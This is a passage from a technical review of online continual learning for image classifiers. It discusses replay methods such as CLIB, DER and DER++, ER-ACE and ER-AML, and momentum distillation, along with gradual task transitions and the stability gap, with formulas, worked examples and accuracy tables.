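| ER | 56.0 | 58.6 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| Balanced buffer, no importance | 62.4 | 64.2 | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| CLIB | 63.0 | 65.2 | 42.8 | 43.8 |

On CIFAR-10, CLIB beat ER by 7.0 points in anytime accuracy, and the simple baseline beat ER by 6.4. The 0.6-point gap between CLIB and the baseline is about the size of the standard deviations, and CLIB's adaptive learning rate may account for some of it. When each class returned periodically, CLIB led the baseline by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, so using sample importance may help a little more in that setting.

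These streams are not i-Blurry, so the exact shares could differ. Still, a score that adds a point or two on one overlapping stream is unlikely to add 16.5 on another. Most of CLIB's gain probably comes from balancing the classes and training on the balanced buffer, which require only labels and a count of the stored examples.

### The cost of choosing carefully

The importance score takes a lot of computation because CLIB measures the loss on the whole buffer after every update. With K = 500 and batches of 16, this runs the network on 31 times as many images as the training step uses. Koh and colleagues suggest updating the scores less often to save time.

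In a 2024 comparison, Seo and colleagues allowed each method the same number of arithmetic operations in training. They estimated that MIR takes about four times as much computation as ER. With equal computation and storage, MIR's anytime accuracy on ImageNet was 7.5%, compared with 20.0% for ER. On CLEAR-100, a collection of photographs whose content shifts over the years, it was 23.2%, compared with 31.6% for ER. They criticise CLIB for its extra passes through the network but leave it out of the main comparison, so its rank with equal computation remains unknown. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) likewise found that computationally demanding selection rules, such as clustering the examples or picking those with the highest loss, did significantly worse than uniform sampling when total computation was similar.

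Two of CLIB's developers, Koh and Choi, worked on the 2024 paper, which drops the importance score. It starts with a network that trains on random batches from a class-balanced buffer. The method changes the sampling to favour stored examples that the network has trained on least in recent steps. It keeps a decaying count for each example and adjusts it for training on classes with similar gradients. Training already produces these gradients, so the method needs no extra passes. On CIFAR-10 with a gradually changing stream, this raised anytime accuracy from 60.8% to 64.6% with 5% more computation.

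In 2023, Koh, Seo and colleagues also kept the balanced buffer and buffer-only training, and added distillation from an average of the network's past weights. On the bell-curve CIFAR-10 stream, their full method reached a final accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 65.2% for CLIB.

CLIB still appears as a baseline, though not always in a fair comparison. *Continual Learning with Support Boundary Experience Blending* (2025) tests on i-Blurry-50-10 and lists CLIB at 73.9% on CIFAR-10, averaged over measurements at the end of each task. Its CLIB figures match those in the 2022 paper on all four datasets, including the standard deviations, so they were almost certainly copied from it. The 2025 experiments start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and train for ten epochs on each task, whereas the 2022 experiments stream each image once. The new method could therefore score higher than CLIB because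 of the pretraining or the repeated passes.

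## Slowly rotating digits: MNIST-360 and Dark Experience Replay, 2020

Buzzega and colleagues built MNIST-360 to test Dark Experience Replay (DER), their method for replay without task boundaries. To make a Blurry-M or i-Blurry stream, the experimenter starts with separate tasks and moves some examples between them. MNIST-360 has no fixed tasks to mix, because the look of every class keeps changing throughout the stream. In the mixture formula $x_n \sim \sum_t \pi_t(n) D_t$, a Blurry-M stream varies only the probabilities π, while MNIST-360 also varies the distributions D.

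### Nine pairs of digits, three times round

The stream shows two digits at a time, starting with 0 and 1, then 1 and 2, and so on up to 7 and 8, followed by 8 and 0. It leaves out 9s because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. The stream goes through the nine pairs three times, making 27 stretches, so each digit is present for two stretches and then absent for seven.

Buzzega and colleagues also rotate each image slightly further than the previous one of its class, so that every digit turns through a full circle by the end. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit and each appears once, so a digit turns by roughly 0.06 degrees per image and 120 degrees per round. The 3 appears first beside the 2 and then beside the 4, and it returns seven stretches later at about the angle where it left off.

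No digit in MNIST-360 appears twice at the same angle, which limits how much the returning classes help. When a 3 returns, the network rehearses the label "3" but not the angles from the previous round, which it can rehearse only from its buffer. On a Blurry-M stream, by contrast, occasional images of an old class reinforce what the network learned earlier because they come from the same set of images.

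The rotation has no point that could count as a boundary. The class changes are easier to spot because each one introduces a label missing from the preceding batches. A learner that tracked recent labels could find all 26 of these boundaries, even though they are not marked in the stream.

### The requirements of general continual learning

MNIST-360 tests what Buzzega and colleagues call general continual learning. In this setting, the learner may not rely on task boundaries during training, gets no task label at test time, and must use a constant amount of memory however long the stream runs.

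The list of requirements does not include a single pass over the data, and one NeurIPS reviewer objected to this omission. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, which used 50 passes per task, the learner received no boundary signal, but whoever repeated each task's data had to know where the task ended. MNIST-360 avoids this problem by showing each image only once.

### Recording the teacher's answers early

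Distillation could in principle protect a network on such a stream, but it normally needs a teacher saved at the end of each task. Written out, the aim is to minimise

$$\text{loss on new data} \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t\,<\,\text{now}} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_t^*}(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ holds the current network's class probabilities, $\theta_t^*$ are the weights at the end of task t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

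The penalty is normally computed from the old data and a snapshot of the network from the end of every task. A buffer of stored images can replace the old data. Recorded outputs can replace the snapshots, because the penalty uses only the snapshots' outputs on those images, and outputs can be recorded at any time. DER records them when an image enters the reservoir, so each stored image has its own teacher, the network as it was at that moment.

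What DER stores are the logits, the raw scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the current network's vector of logits and $z'$ the vector stored with image $x'$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DER}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{stream}}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',z')\sim\text{buffer}}\big[\|z' - h_\theta(x')\|^2\big].$$

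A reviewer asked how the KL divergence had turned into a squared distance, since the two are different things. They agree only in a special case. If the logits change by a small vector d and the recorded probabilities are p, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\,d .$$

When p is nearly uniform over C classes and the changes in d average zero, this equals $\|d\|^2/2C$, a constant times the squared distance. When the network is confident, the KL divergence barely changes when the scores of unlikely classes change, whereas the squared distance counts those changes in full. So DER preserves the whole pattern of scores, including how the wrong classes compare with one another. Researchers call this information "dark knowledge", hence the method's name.

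Suppose a network has three outputs, for the digits 1, 2 and 3. Dark Experience Replay stores a picture of a 3 along with the network's logits for it, (−1, 1, 3), which give "3" a probability of 87%. After training on many other digits, the network's logits for the same picture are (−1, 2, 1), so it now classifies the picture as a 2. The differences are (0, 1, −2), so the squared distance is 5 and its gradient is (0, 2, −4). If a training step acted on the logits directly, α = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1 would move them to (−1, 1.9, 1.2). A real step changes the weights, so it also affects how the network classifies other pictures.

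Plain ER would use the label to raise the score for "3" and lower the other two. DER ignores the labels of stored images and restores the earlier scores, which show that this 3 looks more like a 2 than a 1.

### Why DER++ brings the labels back

Just after a sudden change of class, the network is still biased towards the classes it has already learned, so by recording early, DER stores that bias along with the image.

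Suppose the stream has just moved from the pair 1 and 2 to the pair 2 and 3. The network gives one of the first 3s logits of (0, 2, 1), and the image enters the buffer with these logits, which wrongly rank 2 highest. Once the network has learned the digit 3, it gives the same image logits of (0, 1, 2), which is correct. DER then pulls the logits back towards the old mistake. The gradient of the squared distance is (0, −2, 2), so the same step as before moves them to (0, 1.1, 1.9).

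DER++ adds a third term, the ordinary classification loss on stored images:

$$L_{\text{DER++}} = L_{\text{DER}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x'',y'')\sim\text{buffer}}\big[\ell(y'', f_\theta(x''))\big].$$

With α = 0 and β = 1, this is ER. For the 3 in the example, the label's gradient is (0.09, 0.24, −0.33), the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. At β = 0.5, this gradient cancels only about a sixth of the wrong pull on the score for "3", and the logits still drift backwards, to about (0, 1.09, 1.92).

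The balance depends on how the distance term is computed. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), which uses DER++ as a baseline, sets both weights to 0.5 and draws a separate batch for each term. Its distance term is a mean squared error, which averages the squared differences over the outputs instead of summing them, so in a network with ten outputs the pull towards the stored logits is ten times weaker. If the other seven scores are low and unchanged, the label term then outweighs the distance term, and the score for "3" rises. Values of α from two implementations may therefore not be comparable.

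Stored logits have another weakness, which the labels only partly correct. If a 3 is stored before the first 7 arrives, its logit for "7" is arbitrary because the network has not yet been trained on that class. This matters less on MNIST-360 because all nine digits have appeared by the eighth of the 27 stretches, so about three quarters of a reservoir's final contents date from after that point.

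### Accuracy on MNIST-360

Buzzega and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and tested it on all nine digits after the stream ended. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with standard deviations.

| Method | K = 200 | K = 500 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 49.3 ± 2.3 | 65.0 ± 1.5 | 75.2 ± 1.5 |
| Meta-Experience Replay | 48.6 ± 1.1 | 62.2 ± 1.4 | 70.9 ± 0.8 |
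| A-GEM with a reservoir | 28.3 ± 2.2 | 28.1 ± 2.6 | 29.2 ± 2.6 |
| GSS | 43.9 ± 2.4 | 54.5 ± 3.1 | 63.8 ± 2.1 |
| DER | 55.2 ± 1.7 | 69.1 ± 1.7 | 76.0 ± 2.1 |
| DER++ | 54.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 ± 1.6 | 76.0 ± 1.6 |

Without a buffer, the network reached 19.1% accuracy. The last pair of digits in the stream, 8 and 0, makes up about 22% of the test images, so the network probably classified few other digits correctly. Training on all the data together gave 83.0%.

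DER leads ER by 6.0 points at K = 200, by 4.1 at K = 500 and by 0.8 at K = 1,000, where the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. A buffer of 200 holds about 22 images of each digit, or one for every 16 degrees of rotation, while a buffer of 1,000 holds one for about every 3 degrees. Richer information about each stored image presumably matters more when the images are farther apart in rotation.

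The labels in DER++ made no measurable difference on MNIST-360. DER++ finished a point behind DER with the smallest buffer and within about half a point of it with the others. This fits poorly with the argument about biased outputs, because MNIST-360 has 26 sudden class changes. Perhaps two digits at a time are so easy to learn that few images enter the buffer with outputs that favour the wrong digit. The labels did help by 1.4 to 3 points on the disjoint CIFAR-10 tasks.

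GSS scores 5 to 11 points lower than ER. The digits are about equally common, so the stream lacks the imbalance that gave GSS its advantage over a reservoir in the 2019 MNIST experiments. A-GEM gains nothing from a larger buffer, probably because it never trains on the stored images directly.

### The methods left out

Buzzega and colleagues excluded every method they judged to need task boundaries from the MNIST-360 comparison, but they didn't exclude any of the remaining methods for being too slow. Meta-Experience Replay, which they had dropped from the larger benchmarks because it was too slow, could run on MNIST-360.

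The most questionable omission is Function Distance Regularization (FDR), which also stores a network's outputs and penalises departures from them. It records the outputs at the end of a task and compares probabilities, not logits. One reviewer argued that the time of recording is a set-up choice, not part of the method, and that GEM doesn't inherently need task boundaries either. The meta-reviewer called DER "simple yet highly effective" but told Buzzega and colleagues to correct their descriptions of FDR, GEM and A-GEM before publication.

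On disjoint CIFAR-10 with K = 500, FDR reached 28.7% and DER 70.5%. DER changed both when outputs are recorded and the form of the penalty, so this result doesn't show which change matters more. A table entry for a version of FDR that recorded its outputs on insertion would have helped separate the two effects.

Buzzega and colleagues tested whether the stored outputs carry extra information by training new networks from scratch on only the final buffers from the CIFAR-10 stream. DER's buffer produced a more accurate network than ER's or FDR's, and the difference was largest for small buffers.

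### Beyond nine digits

MNIST-360 shows that replay can work without any boundary signal when a small network sees a gradually changing stream once. Its images are simple and it has only nine classes, and one reviewer asked for standard image datasets under the same conditions. The digits rotate at only one speed, so the results can't show how speed matters. DER++ also helps when the change is abrupt. On Rotated MNIST, where the angle jumps at random between 20 tasks, it beat ER by 5.4 points at K = 200.

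Later work has tested DER++ on harder data. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) tests it on GCIL-CIFAR-100, a stream in which tasks share classes and the learner gets no explicit task boundaries. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) uses disjoint MNIST tasks. *DLER* (Lin, Feng and Lee, 2026) uses a single pass over CIFAR-100, split into disjoint tasks. Neither ER nor DER++ uses task boundaries, so the results on disjoint tasks are still informative. The table shows them beside the 2020 results for photographs, as percent accuracy.

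| Stream | K | ER | DER++ | Lead of DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, disjoint, 50 passes (2020) | 200 | 44.8 | 64.9 | 20.1 |
| | 5,120 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 2.8 |
| TinyImageNet, disjoint, 100 passes (2020) | 200 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| | 5,120 | 27.4 | 39.0 | 11.6 |
| GCIL-CIFAR-100 (2025) | 500 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 5.5 |
| | 1,000 | 34.1 | 33.6 | −0.5 |
| MNIST, disjoint (2026) | 200 | 68.5 | 77.1 | 8.6 |
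| | 5,000 | 95.2 | 95.7 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, disjoint, one pass (2026) | 100 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| | 1,000 | 17.6 | 17.2 | −0.4 |

On most of these streams, as on MNIST-360, the lead shrinks as the buffer grows, but on TinyImageNet it widens. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so a buffer of K = 200 holds about one image per class, which may be too few for either method to work with.

The single-pass CIFAR-100 result comes closest to what the reviewer asked for, and it is the least encouraging. DER++ leads Lin and colleagues' ER by 0.6 points at K = 200 and by 1.0 point at K = 500. One possible reason is that the recorded outputs are worse. With 50 or 100 passes, many come from a network that has already learned the class. In a single pass, each comes from a network seeing the image for the first time, and on photographs in a hundred classes its scores are probably still poor. An experiment that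 varied only the number of passes could check this.

Outside classification, the case for replay is weaker. In *Continuous Evolution Pool*, Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested forecasting methods on time series with no tasks, whose patterns come and go. DER++ had a lower error than ER in all 16 comparisons, but a plain forecasting network without replay had a lower error than both in 12 of them. They argue that a small buffer can't cover all the patterns and becomes outdated as the data drift. Forecasting is also scored differently from MNIST-360, which tests every digit at every angle. A forecaster's error depends only on what comes next, so remembering an old pattern helps only if that pattern returns.

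*DRIFT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learning on graphs such as citation networks, shows the effect of smoothness more clearly. It keeps each task's data fixed and varies how gradually one task changes to the next. The smoother the transition, the less the continual-learning methods gained over a network with no protection against forgetting. The benchmark tested ER, A-GEM and GSS but not DER++.

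## Gradual transitions between tasks and the bias towards new classes

The *DRIFT* results suggest that much of the harm from switching tasks comes from switching abruptly. Experiments on images can show in more detail how new classes damage old ones, and whether the damage stops when the new classes arrive gradually.

### Two ways to fade one task into the next

Interpolation changes the proportions of the classes a little with every batch. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, describe theirs as a linear interpolation between CIFAR-10 tasks, but their appendix gives each class a bell curve. In batch t, the chance of drawing class c is proportional to

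$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(t-\mu_c)^2}{2s^2}\Big).$$

The peaks $\mu_c$ lie 500 batches apart, so the classes arrive one after another, not in pairs, each fading in as the previous one fades out. Caccia and colleagues aimed for an average of two different classes per batch of ten, the same as on their disjoint stream. If $s$ is a quarter of the distance between peaks, as their formula suggests, the average is only about 1.3, so they may have used wider curves.

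Michel, Negrel and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representations on the Unit Sphere*, start from a finished disjoint stream and shuffle it locally.

1. Draw a jump from a half-normal distribution with scale σ, which is a bell curve centred on zero with the minus signs removed.
2. Go that many places down the list of remaining images and put the image found there next in the new stream.
3. Remove it from the list and repeat.

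In their experiments, σ is 1,500. With CIFAR-10 tasks of 10,000 images, the next image then has a 5% chance of coming from task 2 when 3,000 images of task 1 remain. The chance is 32% when 1,500 remain and about half when 1,000 remain. The last images of task 1 appear slowly, because only a small jump can reach them. About 100 of them remain after 14,000 images of the stream, and about four after 20,000.

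Because σ is measured in images, the same value blurs short tasks more than long ones. Michel, Negrel and colleagues also split TinyImageNet into 100 tasks of 1,000 images. In that stream, a typical jump is about as long as a task, and several tasks mix at once.

The half-normal shuffle keeps moved examples closer to their original task than the swap used to create Blurry-M streams. On CIFAR-10, the shuffle moves around 840 images of task 1's classes into later tasks, almost all of them into task 2, while Blurry-10 moves 1,000, with 250 going into each later task. The shuffle also introduces new classes only shortly before their own task, whereas the swap puts examples of every class in the first task. A gradual transition therefore makes the arrival of a new class less abrupt, but the stream later contains hardly any examples of old classes, so the learner has to rely on the buffer to remember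 them.

### How new examples displace old classes

A classifier's last layer holds one weight vector per class, called the class's prototype, and scores an image by how well its features match each prototype. Once the network has learned cats and dogs, their features form tight clusters around the matching prototypes. The network hasn't learned frogs yet, so the features of the first frog images can fall anywhere, often near or between the old clusters. The usual loss then pushes nearby prototypes of the old classes away from the features of each new frog image.

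Suppose a batch contains frogs and horses, both new, and the network gives one of the frogs scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for both "frog" and "horse". The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The gradient on each score is its probability, minus 1 for the correct class:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.61 | 0.22 | −0.92 | 0.08 |
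| Only classes in the batch compete | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Training lowers the scores that have positive gradients. With the ordinary loss, a picture of a frog mostly lowers the score for "cat", even if the network was already classifying cats well. A few such updates can move the cat prototype away from the features of cat images.

Caccia and colleagues found that 100 updates into the second CIFAR-10 task, ER's prototypes for the first two classes were far from the images they should match. By the end of the task, the images had formed clusters again, but the prototypes were still not properly aligned with them. A larger buffer let ER recover over time.

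Class imbalance is another possible cause, since new classes outnumber old ones in the training batches. To separate the two causes, Caccia and colleagues replayed more images as tasks accumulated, up to 40 for every ten new ones, so that all classes appeared equally often. SS-IL, which trains on new and old classes separately, still did better than ER, by 30.3% to 21.0% with K = 200. With K = 1,000 the gap was only 1.3 points. Imbalance therefore can't fully explain ER's weaker results with small buffers, though replaying so much from 200 images may also have caused overfitting.

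*CBA* adds evidence that the images themselves matter. Swapping the classes of CIFAR-10's fourth and fifth tasks greatly changed ER's final accuracy on the first task, even though the class proportions stayed the same.

### Restricting the competition: ER-ACE and ER-AML

The second row of the table above shows the remedy in ER-ACE, short for experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy. Incoming examples compete only with the classes in their own batch, while examples from the buffer compete with all classes seen so far. If $s_c(x)$ is the score of class c for image x and y is the correct class, the loss over a set of classes C is

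$$\ell(x,C) = -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_{c\in C}e^{s_c(x)}},$$

and ER-ACE minimises

$$\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{stream batch}}\ell(x,\,C_{\text{batch}})\;+\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{buffer batch}}\ell(x,\,C_{\text{all}}).$$

The model must still learn to distinguish the frog from a cat, but it does so later, after the frog has entered the buffer. By then the model's scores for the frog might be 1 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog", 3 for "frog" and 0 for "horse". The gradient on "cat" has dropped from 0.61 to 0.11, so training on the frog does much less damage.

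SS-IL restricts competition between classes on replayed examples as well, so nothing trains the network to distinguish the current classes from the earlier ones. In the single-pass experiment, SS-IL's accuracy on the current task was below chance.

ER-AML (asymmetric metric learning) applies the same idea to distances between images. For an incoming image i with features $f_i$, its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{\cos(f_p,f_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{n\in N_i\cup P_i}e^{\cos(f_n,f_i)/\tau}}.$$

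The set $P_i$ holds images of the same class, which the loss pulls closer, and $N_i$ holds images of other classes, which it pushes away. The temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. ER-AML fills $N_i$ only with images of classes in the incoming batch and applies a classification loss over all classes to the buffer.

Most of the metric loss's gain over ER comes from the choice of $N_i$. On disjoint CIFAR-10 with K = 200, ER reached 26.7% accuracy. The metric loss reached 28.5% with all classes in $N_i$ and 41.9% with only the incoming classes.

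Both methods identify the competing classes from the labels in the batch, so they need no task boundary. They reached the following final accuracies (in percent) on the interpolated stream.

| Method | K = 200 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 32.1 | 42.7 |
| DER++ | 31.0 | 41.7 |
| ER-ACE | 44.5 | 50.2 |
| ER-AML | 45.6 | 55.2 |

Caccia and colleagues label these buffers 20 and 100. These must be numbers of images per class, because they list the larger buffer at about 3 megabytes, the size of 1,000 CIFAR images, not 100.

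Caccia and colleagues left out MIR, which replays the examples whose loss an update would increase most, because it "cannot be used in such setting". But Koh and colleagues ran MIR on i-Blurry without task boundaries. MIR's way of choosing examples doesn't need task labels. The version Caccia and colleagues used does need them, because it starts replaying only at the second task and never replays classes from the current task.

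ER-ACE protects old classes partly by learning new ones less well, so its low forgetting makes it look somewhat better than it is. In *CBA*'s tests on disjoint CIFAR-10 with K = 200, its final accuracy was 6.3 points higher than ER's and its forgetting was 29.4 points lower, but its average best accuracy per task (accuracy plus forgetting) was 62%, compared with 85% for ER.

### Does a smoother transition remove the bias?

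If abrupt transitions caused the damage, ER should catch up with ER-ACE as the classes overlap more. Caccia and colleagues varied the overlap, measured as the average number of different classes in a batch, with K = 200, and reported final accuracy in percent.

| Classes per batch | ER | ER-ACE | ER-AML | ER-ACE's lead over ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 36.2 | 40.4 | 10.5 |
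| 3 | 26.3 | 36.8 | 46.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 31.1 | 41.7 | 47.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 10.1 |

Overlap helps all three methods, but ER-ACE's lead stays at about ten points. The first row is telling, because a batch with one class has no competition in it. The loss on incoming examples is then zero, so ER-ACE learns only from its buffer and still beats ER. (The figures for two classes are lower than in the previous table, despite the same buffer size, so only comparisons within each table are safe.)

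Michel, Negrel and colleagues ran the same methods on disjoint and half-normal streams with the same data and buffers. The buffers hold 500 images for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for TinyImageNet. Final accuracy is a percentage averaged over ten runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, disjoint | Half-normal | CIFAR-100, disjoint | Half-normal | TinyImageNet, disjoint | Half-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
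| ER | 52.5 | 54.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| DER++ | 47.0 | 49.5 | 21.7 | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| ER-ACE | 54.2 | 59.9 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 15.3 | 20.9 |
| Fixed directions | 61.3 | 64.4 | 33.8 | 36.3 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| OCM | 68.5 | 47.4 | 29.1 | 26.8 | 19.4 | 18.1 |

ER gains little or nothing from the gradual transitions, and its two-point rise on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the spread between runs. ER-ACE gains more, so its lead over ER grows, from 2.8 to 9.5 points on TinyImageNet. Overlap between tasks probably helps ER-ACE because its incoming batches then contain more classes to compare, while each batch of the disjoint TinyImageNet stream has only two classes.

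Michel, Negrel and colleagues propose "fixed directions", a method that assigns each class its own direction in feature space in advance, at right angles to all the others. The network is then trained so that each image's features point in the direction of its class. Learning new classes can still disturb the features, but it can't change the directions assigned to old classes.

OCM loses 21 points on CIFAR-10. It distils from a snapshot of the network taken at each task boundary, so Michel, Negrel and colleagues had to guess the boundaries. They declared a new task whenever a new class appeared, provided at least 100 batches had passed since the previous change. With σ = 1,500, the first image of task 2 typically appears when about 4,500 images of task 1 remain, so the snapshot would be taken about halfway through task 1.

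### A teacher that needs no boundary

Michel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning*, avoid the question of when to take the snapshot by using a teacher that changes all the time. After each update, its weights become

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}},$$

where θ are the current network's weights and α = 0.01. The network trains on the usual classification loss plus a penalty for departing from the teacher's outputs. For predictions, the method averages the weights of the network and its teacher.

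At this α, the weights from 69 updates ago count half as much as the latest ones. A CIFAR-10 task lasts 1,000 updates, so by its end the teacher retains almost nothing of the weights from before the task and can't serve as a lasting record of old tasks. It more likely helps by slowing sudden changes, which gives the network more time to replay old examples before an update has pushed their classes far away.

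The next table gives final accuracy in percent on disjoint streams and on half-normal streams with σ = 500. It includes a simpler method that trains ER as usual and uses the averaged weights only at test time.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (K = 500), disjoint | Half-normal | ImageNet-100 (K = 5,000), disjoint | Half-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 55.7 | 54.1 | 29.7 | 24.9 |
| ER, averaged weights at test time | 62.1 | 64.1 | 33.1 | 24.6 |
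| ER with momentum distillation | 68.5 | 69.2 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| OCM | 68.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 | 36.4 |
| OCM with momentum distillation | 75.1 | 74.9 | 38.3 | 34.4 |

On the half-normal CIFAR-10 stream, momentum distillation adds 15 points to ER and makes up for all of OCM's loss. Averaging the weights at test time adds 10 of those points by itself, so distillation accounts for only about a third of ER's improvement. On the half-normal ImageNet-100 stream, averaging alone adds nothing, so the whole gain comes from distillation.

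Gradual transitions lowered every method's accuracy on ImageNet-100, for reasons the paper does not explain. In *Perturbing to Preserve*, Zhou, Gao and Xu (2026) found a much larger drop for ER, from 33.9% to 15.0%, on a subset of ImageNet with the same buffer size. Smoothing a stream can therefore lower accuracy even though the learner sees the same images.

Michel, Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the bias is in the last layer. After training on disjoint CIFAR-100 tasks with K = 1,000, they discarded that layer and assigned each test image to the class whose stored images had the closest average features. ER's accuracy rose from 23.0% to 29.0%, so its features could separate the classes better than its last layer did. ER-ACE rose by only 0.7 points, which fits the idea that its loss protects the prototypes. With momentum distillation, ER scored 38.5% using its last layer and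 seven points less using the average features.

In addition to using the moving teacher, Zhou and colleagues alter the weights slightly in the direction that most changes the predictions on stored examples, and train the network to keep its predictions the same despite the change. On their half-normal CIFAR-10 stream, this method reached 69.5% with K = 500, compared with 67.1% for ER with momentum distillation. With K = 1,000, the two results were nearly equal.

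### An adaptor that absorbs the bias

*CBA* adds a small network, the Continual Bias Adaptor, after the classifier during training to correct its outputs. If a batch contains mostly frog images, the adaptor can raise the score for "frog" so that the classifier doesn't have to. The adaptor is removed after training, ideally leaving a classifier without the bias towards new classes.

1. Update the classifier so that its outputs, as corrected by the adaptor, fit a batch of new and stored examples.
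2. Update the adaptor so that the classifier resulting from part 1 does well on stored examples without any correction.

The separation is essential. Training both networks together on the ordinary loss gave 32.0% on disjoint CIFAR-10 with K = 200, worse than the 35.2% for ER with no adaptor.

The adaptor uses no task boundaries. On the Blurry-10 version of CIFAR-10 it had the following effect, in percent and points.

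| Method | K | Accuracy without adaptor | With adaptor | Forgetting without adaptor | With adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 200 | 44.15 | 48.42 | 40.33 | 30.60 |
| ER | 500 | 50.37 | 52.26 | 30.29 | 20.72 |
| DER++ | 200 | 49.25 | 51.38 | 31.50 | 23.75 |
| DER++ | 500 | 51.81 | 52.11 | 33.28 | 17.13 |

Forgetting falls much more than accuracy rises. For ER with K = 200, the average best accuracy per task drops from 84.5% to 79.0%, so more than half of the reduction in forgetting comes from learning the tasks less well. In the last row, an extreme case, forgetting halves and accuracy barely changes. On disjoint CIFAR-10 with K = 500, the adaptor raised ER's final accuracy on the first task from 28.3% to 44.3% but lowered it on the last from 78.5% to 66.2%.

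*Dual-CBA* reports that the original adaptor worsened the sharp but temporary drop in accuracy on old classes when a new task starts. That adaptor's input is the classifier's probability for each class, and these probabilities change so much at a task switch that its corrections no longer fit. The new version adds a second adaptor that receives only the total probability of the old classes and that of the new ones, whose relationship is steadier.

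On CIFAR-100 with K = 2,000, the dual version raised ER from 22.7% to 29.9% at M = 10 and from 26.6% to 31.7% at M = 30. The original adaptor reached 27.8% and 28.2%, so its gain over ER shrank faster as the overlap grew.

The second adaptor may contribute little to the higher accuracy. The dual version also changes batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features using running averages of their mean and variance. New classes dominate these averages during training, so the method recalculates them from the buffer before each test. On disjoint CIFAR-100 with K = 2,000, the dual version scored 29.1% with this change and 25.3% without it, compared with 25.6% for the original adaptor.

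The dual version also depends more on task boundaries. It requires the new classes to be identified, and it resets the original adaptor whenever a task starts. On a Blurry-M stream, classes can therefore be "new" only relative to an imposed division into tasks.

### A dip even when nothing changes

Researchers call the temporary drop in accuracy at a task switch the stability gap. It may not show up in final accuracy, but it does in anytime accuracy, and it matters for any system that is used while it is still learning. Caccia and colleagues attributed the drop to the representations of new classes lying close to those of old ones. That can't be the full explanation, because the gap also occurs when the set of classes stays the same.

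In *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap* (2024), Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues removed every difference between the tasks. They split CIFAR-10 at random into two halves containing the same ten classes, trained a network on one half, typically for 100 passes, and then continued on both halves together. Although the second stage added no new classes and kept all the earlier data, test accuracy fell from 89% to 74% before it recovered. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 65% to 38%. The networks took roughly 3,500 to 4,500 updates to stay consistently above their earlier accuracy.

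The drop was avoidable. Kamath and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from their values before the switch to their values at the end of training, and the loss stayed low all the way. Gradient descent took a different path, and its first updates improved results on each batch but worsened them on the test images.

Keeping the old data reduces the gap. When the CIFAR-100 network continued training on the second half alone, its accuracy fell to 20%. A smaller first task also made the drop larger.

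These results limit what a gradual change of classes can achieve, though they may apply only partly to a single-pass stream. Kamath and colleagues' network had seen the first half of the images about 100 times and the second half never, so the switch was abrupt in that respect. In a single pass, every image is new when it arrives, so there is no such switch from familiar images to new ones.

Zhou and colleagues measured short-term forgetting on single-pass streams by counting the test examples that the network classified correctly at one moment and incorrectly 50 or 100 updates later. On both gradual and disjoint streams, the rate stayed above zero throughout and spiked soon after new data arrived. The spikes are better evidence of forgetting than the nonzero rate, because any network in training will lose some correct answers while it gains others.

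### Losing the ability to learn

As well as causing forgetting, long training can make a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The low accuracy on new classes under ER-ACE or the adaptor isn't evidence of this loss, because both methods suppress new classes by design.

The survey blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* mentions an argument that loss of plasticity is an artefact of hard boundaries between tasks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) tests this by replacing abrupt switches with gradual ones, either interpolating inputs and outputs between tasks or sampling from the tasks. Across four benchmarks, networks kept their plasticity for longer under gradual change. The paper's proposed explanation is that the weights get stuck in a poor solution when a sudden switch reshapes the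 loss.

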